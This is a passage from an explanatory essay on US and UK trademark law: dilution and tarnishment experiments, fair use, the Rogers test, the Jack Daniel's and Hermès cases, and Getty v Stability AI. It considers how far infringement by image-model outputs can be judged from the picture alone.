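Section 1125(c) of the Lanham Act protects famous marks even where nobody is confused. A mark is famous if the general public of the United States widely recognizes it as a sign of its owner's goods or services. Fame within one trade is not enough. The owner can get an injunction against someone who, after the mark became famous, uses a mark or trade name in commerce that is likely to dilute it. The owner doesn't have to show competition or economic injury. (The section excludes some uses, including certain parodies and news reporting.)

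Dilution by blurring means that people associate a newer mark with a similar famous one, and that this association impairs the famous mark's distinctiveness. Beebe, Germano and colleagues (2019), in *Testing for Trademark Dilution in Court and the Lab*, give the example of a small Brooklyn bar called Apple. No customer thinks the computer company runs it. But on hearing "Apple", people who know the bar may have to think for a moment about which business is meant. To decide whether blurring is likely, a court may consider all relevant factors, including these six:

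1. how similar the newer mark is to the famous one;
2. how distinctive the famous mark is, whether inherently or through use;
3. how far the famous mark's owner is the only one using it;
4. how widely people recognize the famous mark;
5. whether the newcomer intended to create an association with it;
6. whether people actually associate the two.

A developer could look up the second, third and fourth factors for each famous mark in advance, and a model can judge similarity from the picture. Blurring therefore looks easier to automate than confusion, which depends more on the user's goods and customers. But none of the six factors directly measures whether the association impairs the famous mark's distinctiveness.

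Most courts accept association alone as proof of dilution by blurring, while a minority require separate evidence of impairment. In 2007 Nike won a dilution case against Nikepal, a company that sold glass syringes and other laboratory products. Nike's expert had telephoned Nikepal's current and prospective customers and asked what came to mind when they heard the name. 87% of them mentioned Nike or its products, and the court took this as evidence of blurring. In a case that Starbucks brought, an appeals court found 3.1% too low to prove an association. The Fifth Circuit has repeatedly rejected simple word-association surveys as evidence of confusion, so a question that helps prove dilution can fail to prove confusion.

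Beebe and colleagues argue that the Nikepal survey doesn't show whether Nike was harmed or helped, because hearing "Nikepal" and thinking of Nike might strengthen the famous brand. They also object to courts that accept confusion surveys as proof of blurring, as the Ninth Circuit did when the maker of Hot Wheels toy cars sued the maker of Hot Rigz. Buyers who think both toys come from one company, they argue, can't be having trouble telling two companies apart. The Supreme Court said in *Moseley v. V Secret Catalogue* (2003) that blurring does not necessarily follow from mental association, but this was a passing remark and many courts have not followed it.

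### Mercedes toothpaste

If blurring makes people stop to think, an experiment might detect the delay. Maureen Morrin and Jacob Jacoby tried this in 2000 with 64 people. The 33 in the treatment group saw six text advertisements. One was for "Dogiva" dog biscuits, and another was for an unrelated business with a famous name, such as Heineken popcorn or Hyatt legal services. They then had to say as fast as they could whether pairs of words, such as "Godiva" and "chocolates", matched.

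For Heineken and Godiva, the treatment group took 836 milliseconds on average, compared with 713 for a control group that had seen unrelated advertisements and 672 for one that had seen advertisements for the real products. The treatment group was also less accurate, getting 73.1% of matches right, compared with 84.3% and 88.9% for the two control groups. There was no such delay for Hyatt, and Morrin and Jacoby suspected that very strong brands are immune.

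In 2006 Chris Pullig, Carolyn Simmons and Richard Netemeyer found that seeing another product advertised under a brand's name could make people slower or faster to link the brand with its original product. In their test of Big Red, a cinnamon chewing gum, people who saw an advertisement for Big Red snack bars were 119 to 334 milliseconds slower to link Big Red with gum or cinnamon. Those who saw one for Big Red bubble gum, a similar product, were 174 to 327 milliseconds faster.

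Beebe and colleagues at first reproduced the delay. In a pilot with 100 people, those who saw an advertisement for Mercedes toothpaste took about 0.19 seconds longer to match "Mercedes" with "cars". But they were also slower on sixteen pairs that had nothing to do with Mercedes, including "McDonald's" and "hamburgers", which took them 0.38 seconds longer. The researchers suspected that the strange advertisement had made people wary in general. In a second pilot, they showed the control group an equally strange advertisement, for Nike toothpaste, and the number of statistically significant delays fell from 29 to 4.

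Beebe and colleagues then ran a larger experiment with 1,343 people. People who saw an advertisement for Mercedes toothpaste took 0.075 seconds longer to match "Mercedes" with "luxury" than people who saw only ordinary advertisements, but no longer than people who saw one for Nike toothpaste. There was also no significant delay for Infiniti, a less familiar car brand, when the control group had seen something surprising. The researchers conclude that the earlier experiments used the wrong control and that the delays they found are not good evidence of blurring.

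This is a convincing criticism of the method, but it doesn't rule out every delay. For "Mercedes" and "cars", the standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.05 to 0.09 seconds, which excludes a delay as large as Morrin and Jacoby's. The interval for "Infiniti" and "cars", about −0.32 to 0.23 seconds, is wide enough to include one. Another measure gave some support for dilution. When asked whether Mercedes and cars matched, 97.2% of the people who had seen Mercedes toothpaste said yes, compared with 99.5% of those who had seen Nike toothpaste, a small but significant difference.

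A separate experiment measured the strength of associations directly. Its 2,012 participants rated on a five-point scale how strongly they linked a brand with words such as "cars", "luxury" and "toothpaste". As expected, the toothpaste advertisements created a new association with toothpaste, which strengthened by 0.37 points for Mercedes and 0.73 for Infiniti. On average, neither brand's links with cars, luxury or wealth became significantly weaker. However, the share who associated Infiniti with cars "a great deal" fell from 58.7% to 51.8%, and the overall shift in answers was significant. For Mercedes, the share fell from 83.8% to 81.2%, and the shift was not quite significant. In another experiment, with 1,009 people, the advertisements did not significantly change how high participants ranked the two brands among cars they knew.

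The Infiniti result is the best sign of blurring in these experiments, and Infiniti is the weaker of the two brands. If very strong brands do resist blurring, the statute protects the marks that need protection least. But all of these experiments tested people moments after they saw one or a few advertisements. Frank Schechter, who introduced the idea of dilution to American law in 1927, was worried about a gradual whittling away of a mark's identity, and a brief session can't rule that out.

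Beebe and colleagues suspect that judges who find blurring are often reacting instead to a newcomer's free ride on a famous name, which would explain why judges accept association as enough. Krabacher (2026) notes in *The Theory of Dilution Crosses the Pond* that the Supreme Court has said the law against dilution is not "motivated by an interest in protecting consumers". A model trained on dilution rulings might therefore learn to flag any obvious borrowing of a famous mark, while one trained on experimental measurements of blurring would flag very little.

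### Does an unsavory association hurt a brand?

Dilution by tarnishment occurs when a mark's similarity to a famous mark creates an association that harms the famous mark's reputation. Courts often presume this harm when someone links a mark with sex or drugs. Linford, Sevier and Willis tested this presumption in two experiments in *Trademark Tarnishmyths* (2023). In the first, participants saw brands in sexual contexts or on cannabis products, which made most of the original brands more desirable.

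The second experiment used banner advertisements for cannabis-infused Skittles and for satanic-themed Sunday sales of Chick-fil-A sandwiches. Very religious participants who saw the satanic advertisements rated Chick-fil-A as less tasty. But conservative participants who saw the drug advertisements rated Skittles as more wholesome, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

Buccafusco, Heald and Bu (2017) had reached a similar result in *Testing Tarnishment in Trademark and Copyright Law*. They showed over a thousand people posters for pornographic versions of popular movies, and found little evidence of harm to the originals and some evidence of a benefit. Linford and colleagues note one exception. Participants who called themselves very socially conservative were less likely to choose a sequel to a movie if they had seen a poster for a pornographic version of it.

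Other studies did find harm. Suneal Bedi and David Reibstein found a significant effect after several exposures to sexual material, but not after a single exposure. Hannelie Kruger and Christo Boshoff reported that sexual advertisements damaged attitudes toward four famous South African brands taken together. Tarnishment therefore seems to occur sometimes, particularly with repetition or among people who find the material offensive, but the evidence doesn't support presuming it in every case.

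The presumption still matters to a developer. In 2021 the design studio MSCHF and the rapper Lil Nas X sold unofficial Nike shoes with satanic imagery and, allegedly, a drop of human blood. Nike's claims included tarnishment, and it obtained a temporary restraining order before the parties settled. A rule against putting famous logos in sexual, drug-related or satanic scenes would be fairly easy to check and would probably prevent some lawsuits, but it would also block many pictures that don't harm the brand.

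### Simulated buyers, similarity scores and brain scans

Language models could make surveys much cheaper by answering in place of people. In *Synthetic surveys as early-stage analytical tools for survey work in litigation*, Weemaes, Sappenfield and Giri (2026) suggest testing questions on simulated respondents before paying for a human survey. They don't propose offering the simulated answers as evidence. They warn that people's tendency to give socially approved answers may carry over into the simulated data, and they are running a study to find out whether it does.

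Some evidence suggests that simulated consumers resemble real ones on a different task, rating how likely they are to buy a product. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (2025), by researchers at PyMC Labs and Colgate-Palmolive, reports that language models gave unrealistic distributions when asked directly for numerical ratings. The researchers therefore had the models answer in words and converted the words into ratings. They tested this method on 57 surveys about personal care products, and Research Live's *LLMs could simulate human survey responses, finds study* describes the results as close to human responses.

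Predicting confusion is a harder test because the model has to predict a mistake. A model that recognizes Norvane's arrow may also know which shoes Norvane makes, and it would have to set that knowledge aside to estimate how many hurried shoppers would get it wrong. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of simulated respondents with human confusion surveys or with court results. A good comparison would use surveys too recent for the model to have read about. It would also check the test and control groups separately, because a model that overstated confusion by ten points in both groups would still get the net rate right, perhaps only by luck.

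Real shoppers are also starting to delegate purchases to AI assistants. IPWatchdog's *AI Chatbots and Trademark Confusion* argues that an assistant can't be confused, so trademark owners will have no case. The article offers no evidence for this. A copied name in a listing might well mislead an assistant, and the person who opens the box can still misread the arrow on the shoe.

Image-similarity scores are even cheaper. A program turns each picture into a list of numbers and calculates how close the two lists are. But the score has no natural threshold at which confusion begins, and the same score could correspond to different rates of confusion for shoes and for industrial pumps. McKenna made a similar point about Reichert's two factors, saying that the degree of similarity between marks is "not found in nature" and that judges use the rest of the evidence to interpret it. According to INTA,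 trademark examiners also use context, considering the factors as a whole from the viewpoint of an average consumer and drawing on their own life experience. A developer could choose a threshold by comparing scores with survey results, but would need enough surveys in each market.

Some researchers have proposed measuring perceived similarity by scanning people's brains as they look repeatedly at similar products. The brain tends to respond less to something it has just seen, so a weak response to the second product suggests the person sees it as similar to the first. Mark Sommers, a partner at the law firm Finnegan, called the proposal interesting and thought a party might first use it to support its own survey or undermine an opponent's, but he did not expect it to reach "prime time soon". Even a perfect scan would measure only similarity, and people can see that two shoes look alike without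 thinking the same company made both.

### The cost of a label

A well-designed survey could give a developer a graded label for one output in one market. "18% net confusion among people who buy running shoes online" is more informative than "infringes", and a model could learn from the difference between 18% and 4%. The developer would still have to choose a cutoff, and the label would cover only part of what a court considers. The label would also apply only to the goods in the survey, so if the marketplace seller used the same picture to sell insoles, the expert would have to interview insole buyers.

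Lim (2022) calls surveys "expensive and misleading" in *Trademark Confusion Simplified*, which proposes reducing the confusion test to three core factors with help from AI. Testing one picture from an image model with two groups of 200 people would take 400 interviews. Testing a million pictures would take 400 million interviews, more than the population of the United States. Even at $2 an interview, that would cost $800 million before paying the expert.

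Close cases need larger surveys. In the Norvane example, narrowing the margin of error from about 8 percentage points to 3 would take roughly 1,350 people in each group instead of 200. Testing for dilution would probably be even more expensive, since the effects in these experiments were small and one of the clearest appeared only after repeated exposure.

A developer could more realistically survey a few hundred pictures and use the results to test a cheaper proxy, such as a panel of simulated buyers. Surveying 300 pictures, with 400 interviews each at $2 an interview, would cost $240,000. Sharing control groups among some pictures would lower that cost, and covering three markets would roughly triple it. Surveys couldn't produce a label for the teacher's slide, because it has no buyers to interview.

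## Why can the same words or image be lawful in one use and unlawful in another?

The teacher with the Norvane slide sells nothing under the forked arrow, so the slide doesn't infringe. Many commercial uses are lawful too. A shop can say which brands it stocks, a magazine can criticize a brand, and a band can sing about one. Several trademark doctrines protect such uses, and most depend more on how someone uses a sign than on what the sign looks like.

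### Describing goods and naming brands

Descriptive fair use protects people who use a word in its ordinary sense to describe their own goods, even if the word is also someone's mark. Under 15 U.S.C. §1115(b)(4), they must use it fairly and in good faith, only to describe the goods, and not as a mark. In 2004 the Supreme Court considered a dispute between two sellers of permanent makeup. One had registered a logo containing the words "Micro Colors", and the other, KP Permanent Make-Up, used "microcolor" for its pigments. The Court held that KP did not have to prove that nobody would be confused, and that the defense can succeed even if some people are, so a survey showing some confusion would not settle such a case.

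The provision also covers descriptive devices, so it can apply to pictures. If another shoe company prints a small forked arrow on an instruction tag to show where the lace divides, the arrow describes the shoe. On the side of the shoe, the same arrow would no longer describe anything, and buyers would probably take it as a brand.

Nominative fair use protects the use of a mark to refer to its owner or the owner's products. The leading case is *New Kids on the Block v. News America* (1992), in which a pop group sued two newspapers that had run paid telephone polls about its members. The Ninth Circuit ruled for the newspapers and set three conditions. The product must be hard to identify without the mark, and the user must use no more of the mark than reasonably necessary and do nothing to suggest that the owner sponsors or endorses the use.

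Circuits disagree about how these conditions relate to the ordinary confusion factors:

- In the Ninth Circuit they replace the factors. In *Toyota v. Tabari* (2010), which concerned car brokers with "lexus" in their web addresses, the court added that the trademark owner has to prove that the use was not fair.
- In the Third Circuit, under *Century 21 v. LendingTree* (2005), the owner must first prove likely confusion using an adapted list of factors. The defendant can then defeat the claim by showing that the use was fair.
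- In the Second Circuit, judges consider the nominative conditions alongside the eight Polaroid factors. The court adopted this approach in 2016 in a case that Beebe reprints, about a school that advertised an instructor as a "Master CISSP". CISSP is another organization's certification, and it has no "master" level.

An honest magazine review would probably pass all three versions of nominative fair use. In a closer case, such as the one over "Master CISSP", the result could depend on which side has to prove what. A developer who wants a model to apply nominative fair use has to choose a version or find out where the user might face a lawsuit.

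### Uses that cannot dilute a famous mark

The federal dilution provision has its own list of exclusions. One covers nominative or descriptive fair use of a famous mark, including parody, criticism and comment aimed at the mark's owner or its goods, and advertising that lets consumers compare products. It doesn't protect anyone who uses the famous mark "as a designation of source" for their own goods or services. Two other exclusions, for news reporting and commentary and for "any noncommercial use of a mark", don't state this limit.

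"Noncommercial" has a broader meaning here than in ordinary speech. Courts have applied the exclusion to expression that does more than propose a sale, even if someone sells the expression itself. A pop song can therefore count as noncommercial even though a record company releases it to make money.

### The Rogers test

In 1986 Federico Fellini released *Ginger and Fred*, a film about two Italian dancers who had once imitated Ginger Rogers and Fred Astaire. Rogers sued, claiming the title would make people think she was involved. In *Rogers v. Grimaldi* (1989), the Second Circuit held that courts should apply the Lanham Act to artistic works only where avoiding confusion matters more to the public than free expression. Under its test, using a mark in an artistic work does not violate the Act if the use has some artistic relevance to the work and does not explicitly mislead people about the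 work's source or content. Every circuit that considered the test adopted it, according to Jenner & Block's *Unpacking the Supreme Court's Decision in Jack Daniel's*.

Both parts of the test are hard for an owner to meet. In *Punchbowl, Inc. v. AJ Press, LLC*, Judge Daniel Bress (2024) explains that in the Ninth Circuit any artistic relevance above zero was enough, and that a use was explicitly misleading only if it made something like an overt false claim about the source. Mattel lost its suit over the song "Barbie Girl" because the song satirized the Barbie lifestyle and nothing in it suggested that Mattel had produced it.

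The Rogers test is much closer to a rule than the Polaroid factors are. Without sales figures or a survey, a language model could read the lyrics of "Barbie Girl" and decide, fairly reliably, whether the name has anything to do with the song and whether the lyrics attribute the song to Mattel. It is harder to decide which uses qualify for the test. Before 2023, the Ninth Circuit required only that the trademark owner was trying to use the Lanham Act against expression protected by the First Amendment. It even applied the test when the makers of the television series *Empire* used that name as an umbrella brand.

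### Bad Spaniels

In 2014, the dog toy company VIP Products introduced a squeaky toy shaped like a bottle of Jack Daniel's. The company's other parodies have included Dos Perros and Heini Sniff'n. The toy has the whiskey's square bottle, black label and white lettering, but "Jack Daniel's" becomes "Bad Spaniels", "Old No. 7" becomes "Old No. 2", and the contents are given as "43% POO BY VOL." On the back, VIP stated that the product was not affiliated with the distillery.

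Jack Daniel's demanded that VIP stop selling the toy, and VIP sued for a declaration that it was lawful. After a four-day trial without a jury, Judge Stephen McNamee ruled for Jack Daniel's in 2018 on both confusion and tarnishment. He gave "prevailing weight" to a survey in which 29% of potential buyers were confused, according to Dorsey & Whitney's *Jack Daniel's Remand, Part I* (2025). The Ninth Circuit reversed the dilution ruling in 2020 and vacated the finding of infringement. The court wrote that the toy was "surely not the equivalent of the Mona Lisa" but was still an expressive work, so the Rogers test applied. McNamee then ruled for VIP on both claims, and the Ninth Circuit affirmed in 2022.

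The Supreme Court unanimously vacated that result in *Jack Daniel's Properties, Inc. v. VIP Products LLC* in June 2023. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the Court that the Rogers test does not apply when someone uses a mark to identify the source of their own goods. VIP had conceded that it used the Bad Spaniels name and trade dress in this way. The toy's humor did not change this, because few cases would reach the question of confusion if every funny or expressive mark qualified for Rogers. Kagan also rejected VIP's defense to the dilution claim, because Congress had exempted parody from dilution liability only when it doesn't identify the source of the parodist's goods, and treating all parody as noncommercial would have erased that limit.

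The Court did not decide whether the Rogers test is right for other kinds of use. Ramsey writes in *Resolving Conflicts Between Trademark and Free Speech Rights* that many trademark lawyers and professors had hoped for more guidance. The Court did say that a parody could still affect the ordinary confusion analysis, because people seldom expect a company to mock its own product.

When the case returned to McNamee, he decided it on the record from the first trial, finding in January 2025 that the toy called the whiskey to mind but contrasted with it humorously enough to dispel confusion. Taking parody into account "neutralizes or flips three important factors", including the similarity of the marks, according to IP Update's *Dog Toy Maker in the Doghouse (Again) for Tarnishing Jack Daniel's Marks*. Similarity is one of the two factors that predicted nearly every result in Reichert's data.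 But a parody has to resemble its target, so its resemblance is weaker evidence that buyers will be confused. A filter that blocked pictures in order of similarity would block the most recognizable parodies first.

McNamee now gave the same survey "little weight". Justice Sotomayor had pointed out that some respondents seemed to think a parodist needs the brand's permission. One mistakenly believed that the toy's maker "had to get" permission, and so inferred that Jack Daniel's had approved the toy. Sotomayor worried that companies rich enough to commission surveys could use such answers to veto mockery.

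VIP therefore won on confusion, but McNamee held that the toy tarnished the Jack Daniel's marks by associating a drink with dog feces. Baker Donelson's *Bad Spaniels, Good Law* observes that the jokes that helped VIP on confusion hurt it on tarnishment.

On August 4, 2026, the Ninth Circuit vacated the resulting injunction and ordered judgment for VIP. In *VIP Products, LLC v. Jack Daniel's Properties*, Judge Milan Smith (2026) compared the marks one at a time. Jack Daniel's had proved that its name and trade dress were famous, but not that "Old No. 7" was famous on its own, so the court did not count "Old No. 2" as a tarnishing mark. "43% POO BY VOL." did not imitate a trademark, because "40% ALC. BY VOL." is not one. That left the name "Bad Spaniels" and the look of the toy, neither of which is tarnishing in itself.

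Jack Daniel's could still have won by showing that VIP's use was likely to harm its reputation. Its expert, Itamar Simonson, relied on a theory that people remember a brand as a network of associations, and argued that the toy had added defecation to that network. He cited research on disgust toward food and drink but had not studied this toy. Smith found no evidence that a joke on a dog toy causes the same disgust as a joke on something people drink. He also faulted Simonson for ignoring the parody. A parody used as a brand has no automatic defense to dilution, but a court must consider whether people who get the joke will think less of its target.

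Smith's demand for evidence about the particular product is consistent with the experiments on tarnishment, which found harm only in some cases. *It's Hard for Parodic Products to Tarnish Famous Trademarks* (2026), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, predicts that trademark owners will have a hard time if this remains the standard. The exact scope of the ruling is less certain. Tushnet, who represented a group of law professors in the case, writes on her blog that the famous trade dress "seems to mean" the bottle's shape and general colors, not the printed parts (*not with a bang, but with a whimper of whipped dogs?*, 2026). The court did not decide VIP's argument that the tarnishment provision is unconstitutional.

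| Ruling | Confusion | Dilution |
|---|---|---|
| Trial court, 2018 | Infringes | Tarnishes |
| Ninth Circuit, 2020 | Vacated; apply Rogers first | Lawful |
| Trial court, affirmed 2022 | Lawful | Lawful |
| Supreme Court, 2023 | Vacated; Rogers does not apply | Vacated; the noncommercial exclusion does not apply |
| Trial court, January 2025 | Lawful | Tarnishes |
| Ninth Circuit, August 2026 | Not at issue | Lawful |

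The toy and the trial evidence stayed the same throughout the case, but a developer using it as a training example would have had to change the label several times. The final label, "lawful", would leave out the reasons, so a model might learn from it that parodies are safe. The result depended partly on VIP's concession about its branding and on an expert who hadn't tested the toy, and a photograph would show neither.

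### Where courts have drawn the line since 2023

After *Jack Daniel's*, whether the Rogers test applies depends mainly on whether the defendant uses the sign as a mark. This is sometimes harder to determine than it was in that case, where VIP had conceded the point.

In December 2023, the Second Circuit applied *Jack Daniel's* to the Wavy Baby, a sneaker by MSCHF, the studio behind the satanic Nikes. The shoe looked like a distorted Vans Old Skool, and MSCHF described it as a comment on sneaker culture. According to Mark Sommers of Finnegan, the court held that *Jack Daniel's* foreclosed MSCHF's argument. MSCHF had put its own name on the shoe, but the court found that it had also used Vans' designs to brand its product. The ruling upheld an order stopping sales before trial and was not a final judgment.

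A company that loses the protection of *Rogers* can still win the case. Punchbowl, which sells online invitations, sued the publisher of Punchbowl News, a political newsletter named after the Secret Service's nickname for the US Capitol. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit ruled for the newsletter under *Rogers*. After *Jack Daniel's*, the court withdrew that opinion, and in January 2024 it held that *Rogers* did not apply because the newsletter used "Punchbowl" to identify its own news products.

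The trial judge then applied the ordinary factors and ruled for the newsletter again. He gave the mark only weak protection, according to MSK's *Punchbowl v. AJ Press*. The services were very different, and he thought it significant that one had mostly female users and the other mostly male. About 100 people had sent messages to the wrong company, but each company received thousands of queries a year, according to *Punchbowl, punchback* (2024) on Tushnet's blog. Law360's *Punchbowl, Inc. v. AJ Press LLC* lists this August 2024 judgment as the latest ruling.

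*Hermès v. Rothschild* concerns pictures and is the closest of these cases to an image model's situation. In 2021 the artist Mason Rothschild began selling digital images of fur-covered Birkin handbags as NFTs, which are tradable records of ownership on a blockchain. He called them MetaBirkins and sold them through metabirkins.com. In *Opinion and Order*, Judge Jed Rakoff (2023) explained why he had refused to decide the case without a trial. One question in the case was whether Rogers or the ordinary confusion test should govern the images. In February 2023 a jury found Rothschild liable for infringement, dilution and cybersquatting (registering a web address in bad faith to profit from someone's mark), and awarded Hermès about $133,000.

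Much of the case depended on how Rothschild sold the images. Several publications, including *Elle*, wrongly reported that Hermès was involved. In denying a new trial, Rakoff called the references to the Birkin marks "explicit and central" to Rothschild's venture, according to The Recorder (2025). He focused on the web address and the name of the NFTs, which Rothschild could have changed without altering the images.

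Rothschild could not sell the images as MetaBirkins, but Rakoff later allowed him to let a museum show them. The museum, in Stockholm, wanted them for an exhibition about Andy Warhol and business art. Rakoff at first refused to confirm that Rothschild could give permission without violating the injunction. According to The Fashion Law's *Hermès v. Rothschild* (2024), he agreed in May 2024, after the museum promised to post a prominent notice saying that a jury had found that Rothschild intended to confuse the public.

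Having a model add a disclaimer to every picture would not necessarily solve the developer's problem. Rothschild's website had a disclaimer and he lost at trial, and VIP's toy had one when McNamee first ruled against the company. The museum's notice was much more explicit, and visitors were not there to buy the pictures.

The Second Circuit heard Rothschild's appeal in October 2024 and appears not to have ruled yet. One of its judges, Pierre Leval, suggested that Rakoff may have instructed the jury improperly about Rothschild's intent, so the verdict may not stand.

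The line is still disputed in the Ninth Circuit. Pepperdine University, whose teams are the Waves, has sued Netflix over *Running Point*, a comedy series about a fictional basketball team also called the Waves. The series uses the name for the team within the story, but not as its title. *It's Time for the Ninth Circuit to Rein In the Rogers Test—Again* (Hartline, 2026) urges the court to use the case to narrow the Rogers test.

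### Five uses of one tortoise

Suppose an image model draws a tortoise wearing running shoes, with Norvane's forked arrow on each shoe. Norvane is famous. Five people use the same file, all without Norvane's permission.

| Use | Main doctrine | Fact outside the image that matters most |
|---|---|---|
| A shoe seller's advertisement | Likelihood of confusion; also dilution | Whose shoes the seller is selling |
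| A magazine review | Nominative fair use; also the dilution exclusion for news commentary | Whether the review is about Norvane's shoes |
| A satirical cartoon | The Rogers test; also the dilution exclusions for commentary and noncommercial use | Whether the arrow is part of the cartoon or the brand it is sold under |
| A parody T-shirt | The ordinary confusion test after *Jack Daniel's*, with parody as one consideration; also dilution | Whether the company uses the tortoise as its own logo |
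| A private joke | The requirement of use in commerce in connection with goods or services | Whether anyone offers goods or services with it |

If the picture advertises cheap running shoes from another factory, the seller probably infringes, because buyers may think Norvane made or licensed them. If the seller deals in used Norvane shoes, however, the arrow truthfully identifies the shoes, and nominative fair use may protect the advertisement. The fact that a user wants an advertisement is therefore not enough to determine whether the use is lawful.

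The magazine uses the tortoise to illustrate a complaint that Norvane's latest shoe is slow. The magazine needs some way to identify the shoe, and readers don't normally assume that a company sponsors a bad review. If the article were about a different company's shoes, the arrow would no longer refer to its owner, and readers could be misled about who makes the shoes.

The cartoonist publishes the picture in a newspaper to mock Norvane for taking two years to recall a defective shoe. The arrow is relevant to the joke, and the cartoonist doesn't claim that the cartoon comes from Norvane, so the cartoon should pass the Rogers test easily. It doesn't matter that the newspaper charges for its issues.

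The T-shirt is the hardest of the five. The company prints the tortoise on the chest and sews the same tortoise, with its arrow, into the collar as its logo. Under *Jack Daniel's*, using it as a logo means the company can't rely on the Rogers test or the exclusion for parody. A court would weigh the usual factors, and the company could argue that buyers will get the joke. But its position is weaker than VIP's in one respect, because whiskey makers rarely sell dog toys, while running-shoe companies often sell T-shirts. Buyers could more easily think that Norvane had licensed this one.

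If the collar carried only the company's unrelated name, the company could argue that the tortoise was decoration or comment rather than a mark, and that Rogers should apply. The Wavy Baby case shows that adding one's own name doesn't guarantee success. Still, a detail as small as the collar, which the image model is not given, could change which test a court uses.

The private joke is a message from one runner to a friend who always finishes last. The runner offers no goods or services, so a claim would fail before anyone had to consider confusion or parody. If the friend later sold mugs with the picture on them, that would be a new use and would need its own analysis.

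### What a check can tell from the output alone

The five files are identical but the legal answers differ, so infringement must depend on the use and not on the output alone. The correct label is therefore a function *f*(*x*, *u*), where *x* is the picture and *u* is the facts about its use. If a fraction *q* of the uses of a given picture would infringe, a check that uses only *x* will be wrong about that picture at least min(*q*, 1 − *q*) of the time. For example, if *q* = 0.2, allowing the picture every time is wrong 20% of the time.

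A check on outputs can still be useful, because *q* varies from picture to picture. A print-ready sheet of Norvane price tags has few lawful uses beyond film props and the like, while a picture of a tortoise in running shoes has many. A developer can judge from the output how suspicious to be, and for some pictures this may be enough to make a sensible decision.

Better measures of similarity wouldn't remove the limit. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, propose a statistical test of whether two creative processes, such as an image model and a group of artists, produce distinguishable sets of works. They note that legal doctrines often include other factors, such as market overlap, commercial purpose and the sophistication of consumers. Comparing the works doesn't cover these factors, which distinguish the shoe seller's use from the magazine's.

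### Can the model just ask?

Some of the missing facts may be in the prompt. A request for "a funny picture for our review of the new Norvane" gives the picture's purpose and the target of the joke. If the prompt lacks these facts, the model may have to rely on what the developer knows about the setting, or ask a follow-up question.

How much a question helps depends on how many people answer it falsely. Suppose 1,000 users request the tortoise, 200 of them for uses that would infringe. The model asks whether they will use the picture to sell or advertise anything. The 800 lawful users all answer truthfully; 720 say no, and 80, such as dealers in used Norvane shoes, say yes. Of the other 200, 50 lie and say no.

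Of the 770 people who say no, 50 (about 6.5%) would infringe. The developer in the earlier example, who blocked every picture with a probability of infringement above 10%, would have refused all 1,000 requests without the question. With it, the developer can serve 720 lawful users but also lets 50 infringing uses through. Of the 230 people who say yes, about 65% would infringe, so the model should ask them what they sell before deciding.

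If 100 of the 200 lied, 12.2% of those who said no would infringe, and the developer would again refuse everyone. The break-even point is 80 liars, or 40% of the 200. The share of liars will probably rise over time, because people who want to mislead buyers will learn which answer gets them the picture. A developer would need to keep checking whether the answers are true, for instance by looking for its pictures in online shops.

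Users can also give wrong answers honestly. Rothschild wrote that the First Amendment gave him "every right" to create his art, and a jury disagreed. Even the judges in the Bad Spaniels case disagreed about what the law protected. Most users can't answer "Is this fair use?" because it calls for a legal conclusion. A model would do better to ask what the user sells, whose product the picture refers to, and what name or logo will appear on the label. The user probably knows these facts, and a developer could later check some of them against a shop listing.

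A user's plans can also change after an honest answer. The runner may really want a private joke, then decide a month later to print T-shirts. A model could warn that selling the picture would raise different questions, but it can't control the file once the user has saved it.

Even complete and truthful answers would not settle whether the T-shirt is lawful. The model could then apply the ordinary confusion test instead of Rogers, but it would still have to predict whether buyers will get the joke and whether a judge will agree. Judge McNamee had a full trial record about the dog toy and reached opposite conclusions about confusion in 2018 and 2025.

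## What have courts decided about trademarks in AI outputs?

VIP and Rothschild chose the signs they were sued over. When a model adds a sign that nobody requested, a court first has to decide who is using it. Two courts considered such claims in November 2025. In London, a judge found after a trial that the developer of an image model had infringed. In New York, a judge let publishers continue a suit over invented news articles. The disputed outputs in both cases included real companies' marks, exactly or almost exactly.

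### Getty's watermark

Getty Images licenses photographs and illustrations under its own name and as iStock. Each picture on its websites carries a watermark with one of those names, and only customers who buy a license get a copy without it. Some of these pictures were used to train Stable Diffusion, an image model from Stability AI and its research partners. The training data contained so many watermarks that the model sometimes generated new pictures with one.

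Getty sued Stability in 2023, mostly over copyright. It later dropped its claim about training, because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. It also dropped its claim about copied pictures, because Stability had blocked the prompts that produced them. The trademark claim remained, and Justice Joanna Smith (2025) decided it in *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited*. (She is not the Judge Smith of the Bad Spaniels appeal.)

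Three provisions of the UK's Trade Marks Act mattered. Section 10(1) covers the use of an identical sign on identical goods or services and requires no separate proof of confusion. Section 10(2) covers similar signs if confusion is likely. Section 10(3) protects well-known marks against dilution, tarnishment and free-riding.

### Proving that it happened to a real user

For each version of the model, Getty had to show that at least one UK user had probably received a watermarked picture. One user was enough because Stability had not argued that the court should ignore small numbers. But Smith wanted evidence about ordinary use, and most of Getty's tests did not provide it.

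Getty's team had used long captions from Getty's website as prompts, such as one about Barack Obama reviewing troops with the French president. It had also tried captions reworded by ChatGPT and new ones in the same style. Many of these prompts produced watermarks in the earlier versions of Stable Diffusion, but Smith found no evidence that users write such prompts. In a sample of 10,000 real prompts, only one prompt of five or more words, "a flower in the middle of the desert", matched a Getty caption.

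She did accept short prompts containing "vector art" or "news photo", because people had used those phrases to make pictures they posted online. One person had asked for vector art of a factory and received an image with an iStock watermark.

| Version of Stable Diffusion | Watermarks proved in ordinary UK use | Infringement found |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 to 1.4 | Getty Images and iStock | iStock |
| 2.0 and 2.1 | Getty Images | Getty Images, for 2.1 |
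| XL and 1.6 | None | None |

Stability was responsible for pictures made with the versions in the first row only if they were made through its own online services, because a research group in Munich had published the downloadable model. Those versions also produced Getty Images watermarks, but Smith made no finding of infringement about those watermarks because Getty's lawyers had not argued from a suitable example.

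The iStock watermarks were identical to the registered mark. The clearest Getty Images watermark generated by a real user was on a picture of a Japanese temple garden and appeared to read "imaiges". Smith held that the extra letter ruled out a claim under section 10(1) but that the watermark was similar enough to cause confusion under section 10(2). She based her findings on three example pictures and warned that the result might differ for other watermarks, because the model generated each one afresh. A watermark that was only a smear would probably not infringe.

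Getty's team tried 2,600 times to produce a watermark with versions XL and 1.6 and got none, though four appeared in separate copyright tests that used prompts based on captions. Stability's internal messages showed that its staff had worked on removing watermarks from the training data before releasing XL. Smith inferred that this had solved the problem in ordinary use.

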